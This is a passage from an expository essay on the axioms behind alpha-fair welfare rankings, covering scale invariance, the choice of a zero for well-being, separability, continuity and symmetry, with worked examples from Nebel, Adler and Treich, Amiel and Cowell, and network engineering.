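Adler could reply that ratios are the only facts about well-being that matter morally. Nebel accepts that this may be true, but it is an ethical view that doesn't follow from the lack of a natural unit. A defender could also object to the extra constants, since it is hard to see why $10 would be the right value rather than $12. Nebel concedes that simplicity counts in favour of rules without constants. But physicists accept a gravitational constant because the evidence warrants one, and Nebel thinks a sufficiently attractive ethical rule could justify including a constant in the same way.

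In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel gives a deeper defence. If everyone's well-being doubled overnight, Bob would still be four times as well off as Ann, and every other comparison between degrees of well-being would stay the same. If we learn about well-being only through such comparisons, nobody could detect the doubling, and a ranking that depended on it might be unknowable. Some philosophers make a stronger claim about mass, that a world in which everything had twice its actual mass would not be a different world, and one could say the same about well-being.

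Nebel replies that even if we could not detect a uniform doubling, we could still know many rankings, such as those that follow from the Pareto principle. Failing to detect a difference also does not prove that there is none. Nebel adds that the comparison with physics assumes too much. Physicists can say which changes are undetectable because they know the laws, but here the correct ranking corresponds to a law, and the correct ranking is what is in dispute. If doubling everyone's well-being ought to change the ranking, our judgements about the ranking could be evidence that a doubling had occurred. Nebel concludes that the argument gives some reason to prefer scale-invariant rankings, other things being equal, but does not force us to accept the axiom.

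The defence also depends on what utility measures. Everyone's well-being could conceivably double without anyone noticing, but a doubling of data rates, life expectancies or real incomes could be detected. A network operator can tell whether its links have become faster, and a statistical office can tell a rise in real incomes from a change of currency. In those applications, which include most uses of alpha-fairness by engineers, defending scale invariance requires arguing directly that real growth should make no difference.

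### Equal percentages and equal amounts

The standard example of resistance to that idea is the French pay settlement that followed the strikes of May 1968. Nebel quotes Serge-Christophe Kolm's account of it from a 1976 article. Everyone's pay rose by the same percentage, so labourers on 80 pounds a month received 10 pounds more and executives on 800 pounds received 100 more. In Kolm's words, the Radicals "felt bitter and cheated", because they thought the settlement had greatly increased inequality. Kolm attributes this reaction to the Radicals, not to the labourers or the French public.

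The real settlement was less uniform than the one in the story. According to the reinsurance company SCOR (2018), the minimum wage rose by 35 percent, while industry-wide agreements raised other salaries. Kolm's figures are therefore better evidence of how some people reason about inequality than of how the settlement changed French pay.

In his example, the two rises together cost 110 pounds, which could have paid for a flat rise of 55 pounds each. The last column of the table gives Atkinson's measure at alpha = 1, the share of their joint income that the two could give up in exchange for equality.

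| | Incomes | Gap | Ratio | Share they could give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 and 800 | 720 | 10 | 42.5% |
| 12.5 percent each | 90 and 900 | 810 | 10 | 42.5% |
| 55 pounds each | 135 and 855 | 720 | 6.3 | 31.4% |

The percentage rise increased inequality as measured by the gap but left it unchanged as measured by the ratio. The flat rise would have left the gap unchanged and reduced inequality as measured by the ratio. Kolm called measures like the gap "leftist" and measures like the ratio "rightist".

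However, someone can accept scale invariance and still prefer a flat rise to a percentage rise. Moving 45 pounds from the executive to the labourer turns the percentage rise into the flat one, and every alpha above zero favours the flat rise, so the Radicals could have made that complaint within the alpha-fair family. Their disagreement with scale invariance is about how much total income to give up for equality as everyone grows richer.

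For example, the exponential formula with a constant of 200 pounds rates incomes of 80 and 800 pounds as highly as 213 pounds each. If both incomes rise by an eighth, to 90 and 900 pounds, scale invariance requires the equivalent equal income to rise by an eighth too, to 240 pounds. The exponential formula raises it only to 225 pounds. Under this formula, the pair could therefore give up about 52 percent of their joint income for equality before the rise and about 55 percent after it, although the ratio between their incomes has not changed.

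### What students think about doubling incomes

Yoram Amiel and Frank Cowell (1992) tested such views in *Measurement of Income Inequality* by giving a questionnaire to 1,108 students in the United States, Britain, Israel and Germany. The students had some training in economics but had not taken a course covering inequality measurement. Jancewicz, in *Measurement of Income Inequality Re-examined*, translated the questionnaire and repeated the study with 131 students in Warsaw.

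In the numerical part, students judged whether (5, 8, 10) was more or less unequal than (10, 16, 20), which doubles every income, and then whether it was more or less unequal than (10, 13, 15), which adds 5 to every income. People who think in ratios should find the first pair equally unequal and (10, 13, 15) less unequal than (5, 8, 10). People who think in gaps should find (10, 16, 20) more unequal than (5, 8, 10) and the second pair equally unequal.

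The verbal part asked what happens to inequality if each person's "real income" doubles, which rules out a mere change of unit. It also asked what happens if the same amount is added to everyone's income. About 120 of the Warsaw students answered these questions.

| Answer | Amiel and Cowell | Warsaw |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical: ratios decide, in both comparisons | 37% | 16% |
| Numerical: gaps decide, in both comparisons | 17% | 26% |
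| Numerical: "the same" in both comparisons | 9% | 24% |
| Verbal: doubling leaves inequality unchanged | 47% | 45% |
| Verbal: doubling increases inequality | 40% | 39% |
| Verbal: adding a fixed sum leaves inequality unchanged | 35% | 60% |

No majority in either sample said in words that doubling leaves inequality unchanged. The 40 percent who thought it increased inequality chose an answer that included the reason "those who had more also get more". This is the Radicals' complaint, and it does not involve confusing two units. However, every answer option for the doubling question included a reason, and these reasons may have steered some students.

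The answers are also noisy. Someone who marks "the same" in both numerical comparisons, and applies both principles generally, has to say that (1,000, 1,001, 1,002) and (1,000, 2,000, 3,000) are equally unequal, because subtracting 999 from each income in the first list gives (1, 2, 3), and multiplying those incomes by 1,000 gives the second list. Jancewicz interviewed ten of the Warsaw students, most of whom had given puzzling answers, and found that some had used "the same" to mean that they did not know. When Jancewicz asked those who had marked it twice to rank all three lists together, most put them at different levels of inequality. Neither study used a random sample, so we cannot tell from the percentages how common each view is among the public, or whether Polish students differ from the others. Ueda and Hasegawa (2002), in *Perception of Income Distribution*, found less support for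 scale invariance among Japanese students than Amiel and Cowell had found in their samples.

The students answered questions about inequality, whereas the axiom in the alpha-fair theorem is about which list is better. A person could say that doubling increases inequality and still rank lists by the alpha-fair formula. For example, at alpha = 1, the amount per person that Kolm's pair could give up rises from 187 to 210 pounds after the percentage rise, although the share stays at 42.5 percent. We therefore cannot infer from the survey how many students would reject the axiom.

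A later questionnaire study, *Income transformation and income inequality* (Amiel and Cowell, 1997), found evidence that people's views about which income changes leave inequality the same depend on the income levels involved. If so, neither ratios nor gaps alone describe their judgements. A welfare ranking that reflected those judgements would need a threshold or other constant to distinguish low incomes from high ones, which scale invariance rules out.

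The principle of transfers, the counterpart for inequality measures of the Pigou-Dalton principle, also failed to win universal agreement in the 1992 study. *Distributional Orderings and the Transfer Principle* (Amiel and Cowell, 1996) argues that the principle's standard modern form may not suit how people perceive inequality, and that Pigou and Dalton's early work left room for other versions.

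The standard form's rankings can look doubtful. If incomes are (1, 4, 8, 12) and the third person transfers one unit to the second, the result is (1, 5, 7, 12). The transfer narrows the gap between those two but leaves the poorest person further behind the next poorest. The standard form ranks the new list higher for every alpha above zero. Anyone who thinks the new list is worse because the poorest person is further behind has to reject separability as well as the Pigou-Dalton principle, because the transfer does not change the poorest person's income.

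## Why the formula needs a meaningful zero

Scale invariance makes every ranking depend on the ratios between utilities, and those ratios are meaningful only if zero is not an arbitrary point on the scale. For example, the ratio of 20 to 10 degrees Celsius is 2, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36. Both scales put zero at an arbitrary point, so neither ratio measures how many times hotter one temperature is than the other.

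Under the alpha-fair formula with alpha = 1, a gain of one unit for a party at 10 offsets a loss of two units for a party at 20. If we move the zero up by 5, the same parties are at 5 and 15, and a gain of one unit for the first offsets a loss of three for the second. If we instead move the zero down by 10, they are at 20 and 30, and the same gain offsets a loss of 1.5. Neither move changes how well off the parties are or the gap of 10 between them.

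### Choosing a zero for well-being

Economists often infer utilities from people's preferences among gambles. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, point out that such preferences determine neither the unit nor the zero. The lack of a fixed zero doesn't matter when comparing totals for a fixed population, because moving the zero changes every total by the same amount. Using the formula with alpha above zero requires more information, which Adler and Treich supply by choosing a "zero bundle", a combination of consumption, other circumstances such as health, and preferences that counts as zero. The ratio between the utilities of two lives is then the ratio of their distances from the zero bundle.

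They regard the choice of where to set zero utility as an ethical one, and it can greatly change how much priority the poorer person gets. Suppose utility is the logarithm of consumption, and one person consumes $2,000 a year while another consumes $20,000. If only total utility counts, an extra dollar is worth ten times as much when it goes to the poorer person. With alpha = 1, it is worth 15 times as much if zero utility is set at $20, 20 times as much if it is set at $200, and 43 times as much if it is set at $1,000. As the zero approaches $2,000, this ratio grows without limit.

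Adler and Treich call the zero a point of absolute priority. For every alpha above zero, the weight u^(−alpha) on an extra unit of utility becomes infinite as u falls to zero. This is why the long flow in the two-link network gets some capacity at every alpha above zero. In climate policy, the position of the zero affects how much one generation should give up for the next. Suppose consumption grows by 2 percent a year and utility is again logarithmic. Under the plain sum, an investment must return about 2 percent a year to be worthwhile. With alpha = 1, the required return in Adler and Treich's formula is about 2.9 percent if people now consume ten times the zero level, and about 4.9 percent if they consume twice that level.

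The infinite weight may also worsen a problem in climate economics, Martin Weitzman's dismal theorem, in which a small chance of catastrophe can dominate the calculation. A utilitarian can avoid the problem by choosing a utility function whose slope stays finite as consumption falls to zero. Adler and Treich note that this doesn't help users of the alpha-fair formula, because the weight still becomes infinite at the zero bundle.

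### What happens below zero

Below zero, the formula fails in different ways for different values of alpha.

| alpha | Score for utility u | Below zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 × the square root of u | Undefined |
| 2/3 | 3 × the cube root of u | Taking a unit from someone at −8 and giving it to someone at −1 raises the total score from −9 to about −6.2 |
| 1 | log u | Undefined |
| 2 | −1/u | Someone who falls from 1 to −1 raises the score from −1 to 1 |
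| 3 | −1/(2u²) | Someone who falls from −1 to −2 raises the score from −1/2 to −1/8 |

Blackorby and Donaldson's theorem, covered above, mostly rules out keeping the formula for positive utilities and using a different one for negative utilities. Nebel has a short proof that this is impossible if equalising transfers must make things better, rather than just not make them worse.

Suppose four people are at zero, and raising one to 1 exactly offsets lowering another to −0.5, so that (1, −0.5, 0, 0) is as good as (0, 0, 0, 0). By separability, making the same change to the other two people is also neutral, so (1, −0.5, 1, −0.5) is as good as (0, 0, 0, 0) too. By scale invariance, we can double the first comparison, so (2, −1, 0, 0) is also as good as (0, 0, 0, 0). But we can get from (2, −1, 0, 0) to (1, −0.5, 1, −0.5) by two equalising transfers, in which the first person gives one unit to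 the third and the fourth gives half a unit to the second. These transfers should make (1, −0.5, 1, −0.5) better than (0, 0, 0, 0), which contradicts the earlier result that the two are equally good. The same contradiction follows whatever loss offsets the gain.

### Lives not worth living

This matters most for people like Adler, who apply the formula to how well whole lives go. Population ethicists commonly set zero at a neutral life, one that is neither worth living nor worth not living. A life of unrelieved suffering then has negative well-being. If the formula is undefined for negative values, it cannot compare policies that leave even one person below zero, because the total under each of them is undefined. Nebel adds that even if everyone's life is now worth living, the formula would not rank pushing people below zero as worse, because the total would become undefined rather than smaller.

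Adler could restrict the formula to cases in which every life stays worth living, but we are never certain that we are in such a case. His preferred method under uncertainty is to maximise the expected value of W, and even a one-in-a-million chance that somebody's life falls below zero makes that value undefined. We would also need another rule for the excluded cases, and it would have to violate at least one of the axioms that lead to the alpha-fair formula. Nebel asks why we shouldn't then use that other rule in every case.

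Another reply is to put the zero at the worst possible life, so that nobody can fall below it. Adler and Treich lean towards a low zero, at or below the consumption a person needs to survive, but concede that the lowest possible zero may imply counterintuitive ratios between other lives. Nebel doubts that a worst possible life exists, since for any terrible life we can imagine one with much more suffering. Even if one exists, it may be so bad that the formula loses most of the extra weight it gives the worse-off. With a zero 1,000 units below a neutral life, people at 10 and 20 above neutral are at 1,010 and 1,020, and at alpha = 1 the trade-off rate between them is 1.01, compared with 2 if the zero is at neutral.

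A low zero also causes problems when policies affect how many people exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) explains that adding up transformed well-being leads to Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion: for any large population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. If the zero is at the worst possible life and alpha is below 1, the larger population's lives only need to be slightly better than the worst possible one. If alpha is above 1, every life has a negative score, so a large enough number of wonderful lives is worse than any given number of horrible ones.

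Adler and Treich avoid these results by subtracting the score of a critical level from each person's score, so that adding someone at that level is neutral. They suggest putting the critical level above a neutral life and the zero below it. But their method gives up scale invariance when populations differ in size, as in the earlier example of a critical level.

### Resetting the zero for each choice

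Adler and Treich also mention setting the zero at or below the lowest level of well-being in the outcomes being considered. No level of well-being is then negative, but the zero can move whenever the list of options changes.

In Nebel's example, Ann and Bob have equally miserable lives. We can give each of them one unit of well-being, or give Bob three units and Ann nothing. Measured from the lowest level available, which is Ann's present one, the options are (1, 1) and (0, 3). At alpha = 1/2, they score 4 and about 3.46, so helping both ranks higher.

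We can now add a third option, which makes both lives 100 units worse than they are at present. Nobody would choose it, but it contains the lowest level available, so it becomes (0, 0). The original options become (101, 101) and (100, 103), which score about 40.20 and 40.30, so helping only Bob now ranks higher.

| Option | Score with two options | Score with three options |
|---|---|---|
| One unit each | 4.00 | 40.20 |
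| Three units for Bob | 3.46 | 40.30 |
| Both 100 units worse off | not available | 0 |

A much less bad extra option would also change the ranking, because moving the zero down by an eighth of a unit produces a tie and moving it any further reverses the order. Some philosophers accept that a new option can affect which of the old ones are permissible. Nebel thinks it absurd that an option with nothing to recommend it could do so, and warns that people could manipulate decisions by adding or removing such options.

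When alpha is 1 or more, the zero must be strictly below the lowest level because the formula is undefined at zero. The analyst must then choose the margin between them. At alpha = 1, helping both is better if this margin is less than one unit, and helping only Bob is better if it is more.

### Adding a constant to everyone's utility

Network engineers who use data rates as utilities have none of these difficulties. A rate of zero means that no data gets through, and rates cannot be negative. Money also has a natural zero, but it doesn't always provide one for well-being. If utility is the logarithm of consumption, then zero consumption has a utility of minus infinity, and we cannot measure other utilities from that point.

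Adler's *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy* describes an older line of research that applies welfare functions to measures of health, such as quality-adjusted life years, and a newer one that applies them to lifetime well-being. The formula is harder to apply to health because health scales usually put death at 0 and full health at 1, so a state that people consider worse than death has a negative value.

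A common remedy is to add a constant to everyone's utility, but this changes the allocation. In the two-link network, if each flow's utility is its rate plus a constant s, the long flow's share at alpha = 1 is (1 − s)/3, for s up to 1.

| Constant added | Long flow at alpha = 1 | Long flow at alpha = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.24 |

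The links and alpha are the same in every row of a column, yet at alpha = 1, adding a constant of 1 to every rate in the formula leaves the long flow with nothing. With a constant of 0.5, an engineer would have to raise alpha to about 2.1 to restore the long flow's original share of one third. We therefore can't tell from alpha how much priority the worse-off receive unless we also know where the zero is.

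Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, use the formula to study who should be selected for a benefit such as a mortgage or a job interview. They assume that everyone has positive utility, selected or not, and suggest "a positive translation of the utility scale if necessary". One of their scenarios includes people whom selection would harm, such as borrowers who cannot repay a mortgage and face eviction.

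Suppose a lender has one mortgage to offer and uses alpha = 1. The mortgage would raise applicant A's utility from 1 to 2 and applicant B's from 4 to 6. A gets it because doubling a utility adds more to W than raising it by half. Then applicant C applies, and the mortgage would lower C's utility from 0.5 to −2.5. To keep every number positive, the lender adds 3 to all utilities. The mortgage would now raise A's utility by 25 percent, from 4 to 5, and B's by 29 percent, from 7 to 9. B therefore gets the mortgage instead of A, even though C would not get it on either scale.

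The lender could prevent such reversals by fixing the constant in advance and using it for every group of applicants. But this amounts to choosing a zero, and the lender would need a reason for choosing that one.

### What the exponential family offers

The Kolm-Pollak orderings, which add up −e^(−u/c) for some positive constant c, work for both positive and negative utilities. Because they are translation invariant, the third option in Nebel's example makes no difference to the choice between the other two. They rank helping both above helping only Bob if c is below about 2.1 units of well-being, and the order reverses if c is above that.

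The exponential family gives up scale invariance, which is why Adler rejects it. It requires no special level of well-being, but it does require a special difference, the amount c. Adler and Treich note that every rule of this general kind with a strictly concave function needs some such information beyond what the plain sum needs. Whether a fixed difference is easier to justify than a fixed zero depends on the subject. The exponential family has a clear advantage for lifetime well-being, where people disagree about the zero and some lives may fall below it. For data rates, it has the disadvantage described earlier that the shares change when all the links become faster.

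The exponential family also has no point of absolute priority, because the weight on an extra unit stays finite however badly off a person is. With c = 10, that weight doubles for every 6.9 units that a person is worse off, so someone 100 units below another person gets about 22,000 times the weight.

The alpha-fair formula approaches the exponential formula as its zero moves down and alpha rises in proportion. With the zero 1,000 units lower and alpha = 100, the trade-off rate between people at 10 and 20 is about 2.7, almost the same as under the exponential formula with c = 10. An analyst who keeps lowering the zero to accommodate worse lives, and keeps raising alpha to preserve the priority of the worse-off, therefore ends up close to the exponential family, which Adler rejects.

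## Separability, continuity and symmetry: what each excludes

The alpha-fair and exponential formulas add one term per party, each depending only on that party's utility. Rules without this structure can avoid the problem of where to set the zero. Suppose a rule for three people multiplies the lowest utility by 3, the middle one by 2 and the highest by 1, and adds the results. Giving everyone another 100 units raises every score by 600, and doubling everyone's utility doubles every score, so no ranking depends on the choice of zero or unit. The rule still gives priority to the worse-off, but it violates separability.

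### Whether a third person's level should count

Suppose Ann and Bob can have either (8, 21) or (12, 14), and the choice makes no difference to Carol. Under the 3-2-1 rule, which option is better depends on how well off Carol is.

| Carol's utility | Score with (8, 21) | Score with (12, 14) | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 + 16 + 21 = 37 | 0 + 24 + 14 = 38 | (12, 14) |
| 40 | 24 + 42 + 40 = 106 | 36 + 28 + 40 = 104 | (8, 21) |

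Under the alpha-fair formula, Carol's level is irrelevant. The two options tie at alpha = 1, because 8 × 21 and 12 × 14 are both 168. (12, 14) is better at any higher alpha, and (8, 21) is better at any lower one.

The case for separability is that Carol has nothing at stake in a question between Ann and Bob. It seems odd for the answer to depend on how well off she is, especially if she lives on another continent and will never hear of them. D'Aspremont and Gevers add the practical advantage that if unaffected people can't influence the ranking, nobody has to decide exactly who belongs to the society, as long as it includes everyone with an interest in the outcome. Under a rank-weighted rule, the ranking can depend on who counts as a member. Suppose the weights, starting with the worst off, are 2 and 1 for a society of two and 3, 2 and 1 for a society of three. Then (12, 14) is better than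 (8, 21) for Ann and Bob alone, but worse if Carol is included and is at 40.

Separability also appeals to engineers because, under Kelly's scheme for data networks, a sender can adjust its rate using only its current rate and the congestion on its route. Under a rank-weighted rule, it would also need its rank among all flows in the network.

Egalitarians reply that Carol's level matters because it affects how much the choice changes inequality. The 3-2-1 rule scores an outcome as twice the total minus half the sum of the gaps between all pairs of people. The total is 3 units larger with (8, 21) than with (12, 14), which is worth 6 points. With Carol at 0, choosing (12, 14) reduces the sum of the gaps from 42 to 28, which is worth 7 points. With Carol at 40, it reduces the sum only from 64 to 56, which is worth 4 points, because Bob's drop from 21 to 14 takes him further from Carol.

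A large literature supports this position. Nebel and Stefánsson (2022), in *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution*, define egalitarianism by its commitment to the view that a person's contribution to the value of a distribution depends partly on how others are doing. Sakamoto (2020), in *Equity Principles and Interpersonal Comparison of Well-being*, says separability seems the least legitimate of the standard axioms.

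In *The Equivalence of Egalitarianism and Prioritarianism*, Enflo (2022) disputes that separability marks a real division between egalitarians and prioritarians, who hold that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. Enflo argues that both camps can use the same measures. "Worse off" can mean worse off than somebody else or than one would be at a higher level. A prioritarian who means the first has no reason to avoid a rule that depends on people's ranks. Enflo also argues that a minimal egalitarian condition is equivalent to a minimal prioritarian one. The egalitarian condition is that making a pair of people more equal is an improvement, all else equal. The prioritarian condition is that a given benefit does more good when it goes to the worse-off of two people.

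That may well be right about the labels. But the 3-2-1 rule and the alpha-fair formula with alpha above zero both meet these minimal conditions, and they differ on whether Carol's level can matter. Anyone who wants to apply a formula has to settle that question, whichever camp they belong to.

### Ebert's theorem on rank weights

Rank-separability, the weaker axiom that Sakamoto (2021) prefers, lets us ignore a change in an unaffected person's level only if nobody's rank changes. Moving Carol from 40 to 50 can't affect the choice between Ann's and Bob's options, because Carol stays on top, but moving her from 40 to 0 can, because that changes the ranks.

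D'Aspremont and Gevers report a theorem, based on results that Udo Ebert published in 1988, about what happens when this axiom replaces separability. For three or more parties with positive utilities, and with the other five axioms in place, the ranking must come from a rank-weighted version of the alpha-fair formula:

W = the sum over all ranks k of w_k × u_(k)^(1 − alpha) / (1 − alpha)

Here u_(k) is the k-th lowest utility, and log u_(k) replaces the power at alpha = 1. The weights w_k are positive and never increase with k. D'Aspremont and Gevers state the result for exponents strictly between 0 and 1 and for the weighted product. When utilities are positive, the axioms also hold for an exponent of 1 and for negative exponents, so alpha can again be any non-negative number. Setting alpha = 0 gives the rank-weighted total, which Ebert discusses in *Rawls and Bentham reconciled*. The 3-2-1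 rule is one example of such a total.

Rank-separability already yields the power function in this theorem. The stronger axiom used in the theorem for the alpha-fair family, full separability, adds only that the weights are equal.

The difference matters most to someone who thinks that neither the zero nor the unit of utility has any meaning. That person has to accept the plain sum under full separability and continuity, but can use any rank-weighted total under rank-separability, including those that give the worst-off a great deal of priority. Rank-weighted totals also work when utilities can be negative, while the other values of alpha don't, even with rank weights. Sakamoto (2021) shows that the Pigou-Dalton principle then leaves only the rank-weighted totals from this family.

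When Sakamoto (2020) also drops continuity, he derives a rule he calls generalised leximin, which divides the ranks into groups from the bottom up and calculates a weighted total for each group. It compares the totals for the lowest group first and moves to the next group only if they tie. The rule is leximin when every rank forms its own group, and the rank-weighted total when all ranks form a single group.

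A defender of separability can point to the difficulty of choosing the weights in a rank-weighted rule. Nebel and Stefánsson consider a population of 10,000 in which equality deserves a little priority between neighbours in the ranking. For each pair of neighbours, there is some level w at which it is better for both to have w than for one to have w − 0.9 and the other w + 1. Each rank's weight can then be at most nine-tenths of the weight just below it. These ratios compound over 10,000 ranks, so the rule must prefer everyone at w to half the people at w − 2 and the other half at w + 1.23 × 10^229.

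Weights that fall more slowly avoid this result but do little for the people at the bottom. The standard Gini weights are the odd numbers, starting with 1 for the best-off. In a population of 10,000, the worst-off person has a weight of 19,999 and the next-worst-off 19,997, so the worst-off has almost no priority over the next. This is a problem for rank-weighted rules, but it doesn't justify separability, because Nebel and Stefánsson also raise a similar problem for the alpha-fair formula.

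### Absolute priority and strict thresholds

Continuity excludes views that give some claims absolute priority. Leximin ranks (1, 3) above (1, 2) because the second person gains and the first is unaffected. If the first person in (1, 3) loses any amount, even a billionth of a unit, the ranking reverses. Nebel uses this example to show why leximin fails the axiom.

Leximin cannot be adjusted to satisfy continuity as long as a gain to the worse-off of two people always outweighs any loss to the better-off one who remains ahead. Sakamoto (2020) gives a short proof. By the Pareto principle, (1, 3) is better than (1, 2). By the absolute priority given to the worse-off, (1 + e, 2) is at least as good as (1, 3) for every positive e below 1. As e shrinks towards zero, continuity requires (1, 2) to be at least as good as (1, 3), which contradicts the first step. Max-min fairness avoids this contradiction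 only by treating (1, 3) and (1, 2) as equally good.

Strict sufficiency rules violate the same axiom. Suppose a rule ranks distributions by people's total shortfall from 10 units, smallest first, and breaks ties in favor of the larger overall total. It ranks (10, 1,000) above (10, 15), since nobody falls short in either and the first has the larger total. But it ranks (9.999, 1,000) below (10, 15), because the first person's shortfall of a thousandth of a unit outweighs an extra 985 units for the second person.

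D'Aspremont and Gevers defend continuity as protection against slight errors of measurement. A survey could put somebody at 9.999 instead of 10, and it would be worrying if that difference decided the policy. This is a reason to be cautious in using a discontinuous rule, but only a weak argument that the rule is wrong. A believer in strict thresholds can reply that errors leave us unsure which outcome is better, just as an error in measuring a river's depth can leave us unsure whether it is safe to wade across.

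Continuity excludes a threshold only if crossing it takes precedence over everything else. Nebel and Stefánsson describe a continuous rule that takes the square root of each utility up to 16 and continues in a straight line from there, so that the worse-off have priority only below 16. The rule is also separable and satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle. Of the six axioms, it violates only scale invariance.

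Nebel and Stefánsson note that most contemporary theorists find leximin's absolute priority for the worst off implausibly extreme. In a large population where everyone is badly off, leximin would give the worst-off person a tiny benefit rather than give any number of slightly better-off people a benefit of any size. But leximin has one attractive property that the alpha-fair family lacks, and many people who reject leximin still want that property.

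### Many small gains against one large loss

Under the alpha-fair formula, enough small gains to well-off people always outweigh a loss to the worst-off person, unless that loss takes the person all the way to zero. This holds even when alpha is high. With alpha = 5, each person's term is −1/(4u⁴). If one person falls from 1 to 0.9, their term drops by about 0.131. If another rises from 10 to 11, their term goes up by about 0.0000079. It therefore takes about 16,500 people moving from 10 to 11 to outweigh the loss.

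| alpha | People who must rise from 10 to 11 to outweigh one person's fall from 1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 13 |
| 3 | 136 |
| 5 | About 16,500 |
| 10 | About 2.7 billion |

Smaller gains require more people to outweigh the loss. At alpha = 5, about 13 million people rising from 10 to 10.001 would suffice. A higher alpha raises the number needed, but some finite number is always enough, because each gain adds a fixed positive amount to W and the loss subtracts a finite one.

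Thomas Scanlon's best-known example, which Sakamoto (2025) quotes in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, is meant to show that such sums can mislead. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station and is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should not wait for the match to end, however many people are watching. Under the alpha-fair formula, a large enough number of viewers would justify waiting, provided that each loses something from the interruption and Jones's well-being stays above zero.

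Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, examine whether a ranking can rule out such trade-offs without giving the worst off absolute priority. Their main obstacle is replication invariance, the axiom that replacing each person with the same number of copies never changes a ranking. For alpha-fair rankings, this means using the same alpha for a town as for a country. The six axioms do not require this, because they apply to a fixed number of parties.

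The proof works by repeating a small sacrifice. It starts with 100 people at 0 and 400 people at 200. Suppose that raising one of the poorest people by 3 units is an improvement even if each of the 400 loses one unit, because no number of such small losses should outweigh the gain. After this step is repeated for each of the 100 poor people, the poor are at 3 and the rich are at 100, and every step was an improvement.

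Take a society of five. Suppose we judge it better for one person to have 0 and four to have 200 than for one to have 3 and four to have 100, since four people gain 100 units each and one loses only 3. Copying each person 100 times gives the two large populations above, which we ranked the other way. Anyone who accepts replication invariance and both judgements must therefore say that each population is better than the other. Fleurbaey and colleagues show that this conflict arises wherever one draws the lines between small and large.

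In *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010) conclude that someone who accepts replication invariance and refuses to let tiny gains to many outweigh a large loss must give the worst-off full priority. In a questionnaire study, *The Tyranny Puzzle in Welfare Economics*, Fleurbaey, Cowell and Tungodden found that a majority of participants rejected each of the two "tyrannies".

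### Ways to refuse the trade-off

One option is to keep continuity and give up separability. Fleurbaey and colleagues discuss the geometric Gini rule, which gives the best-off person a weight of 1, the next 2, the next 4, and so on. The worst-off person's weight is greater than everyone else's combined, so a gain to that person outweighs equal or smaller losses to any number of others. But a large enough gain to the others can outweigh a small loss to the worst-off.

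The drawback is that priority depends on the size of the population. The geometric Gini score is 15 for (5, 5) and 16 for (3, 10), so the unequal list is better. With two copies of each person, the scores are 75 and 66, so the equal list is better. Fleurbaey and colleagues admit that this might make sense, since inequality in a larger population means that more people are disadvantaged, but they doubt that it solves the problem. In a society of 1,000, the worst-off person's weight is about 5 × 10^300 times the best-off person's, which is very close to absolute priority in practice.

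Sakamoto (2025) traces the conflict to how we count the people who gain. If a fixed number of people with large enough gains can always outweigh a small loss to one person, the conflict with Scanlon's kind of priority remains even without replication invariance. If the people who gain must instead make up a fixed share of the population, the two requirements are compatible. The same number of viewers could then justify a small loss to one person in a village but not in a country, which some people will find no easier to accept than the original trade-off.

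Another option is to add up harms only when they are similar enough in size. Kowalczyk, in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, says that many ethicists lean towards this view. They would save one person's life rather than any number of people's fingers, but would save a large enough number of people's arms rather than one life. So the view that the alpha-fair formula excludes here is mainstream, even if strict leximin is not.

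Scanlon and Thomas Nagel's proposal to compare two options by the strongest complaint any individual has against each is hard to turn into a ranking. Fleurbaey and colleagues measure complaints by differences in the square roots of utilities. On this measure, (1, 1, 15) beats (1, 0, 17), because the second person's complaint of 1 is larger than the third person's of about 0.25. Similarly, (1, 0, 17) beats (0, 0, 25). But (0, 0, 25) beats (1, 1, 15), because the third person's complaint is about 1.13 and nobody else's exceeds 1. These comparisons form a cycle, so they cannot produce a social welfare ordering, continuous or not.

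Defenders of the alpha-fair formula can therefore say that its trade-offs are unavoidable in a consistent ranking that neither changes with population size nor depends only on the worst-off. The chain of 100 steps also supports their case, because each loss of one unit looks trivial, but always accepting such losses leaves 400 people with half of what they had and 100 people with 3 units each.

Raising alpha to meet Scanlon's objection creates another problem. When alpha is above 1, the term u^(1 − alpha)/(1 − alpha) can never rise above zero, which limits how much any gain can add. Suppose everyone starts at the same level. At alpha = 5, if half the population loses 16 percent of its utility, no gain to the other half can make up for it. At alpha = 10, a loss of 7.5 percent is enough. Nebel and Stefánsson prove a general result of this kind for separable rules that give priority to the worse-off.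 They find it hard to accept that such a modest loss should outweigh unlimited gains, even if there is independent reason to think the moral value of well-being has an upper limit. At alpha = 5, the formula can therefore seem to protect the worse-off far too much in this case, though it can seem to protect them too little in another.

### Named parties and their weights

Symmetry treats (10, 20) and (20, 10) as equally good, whoever the two people are. The 3-2-1 rule respects it, because the largest weight goes to whoever happens to be worst off. Weights that belong to particular parties do not. If party i has weight w_i, the weighted alpha-fair welfare function is

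W = the sum over all parties of w_i × u_i^(1 − alpha) / (1 − alpha)

with w_i × log u_i at alpha = 1. Engineers use this version to favour some flows over others. With alpha = 1 and weights of 2 and 1, the best division of 12 units is 8 and 4, and a transfer back towards equality makes things worse, so unequal weights violate the Pigou-Dalton principle as well as symmetry.

Symmetry excludes more under some other sets of axioms. D'Aspremont and Gevers show that for positive utilities, the Pareto principle, continuity and individual scale invariance lead to a weighted product, in which each party's utility is raised to a power that can differ between parties. Adding symmetry makes these powers equal, which gives proportional fairness.

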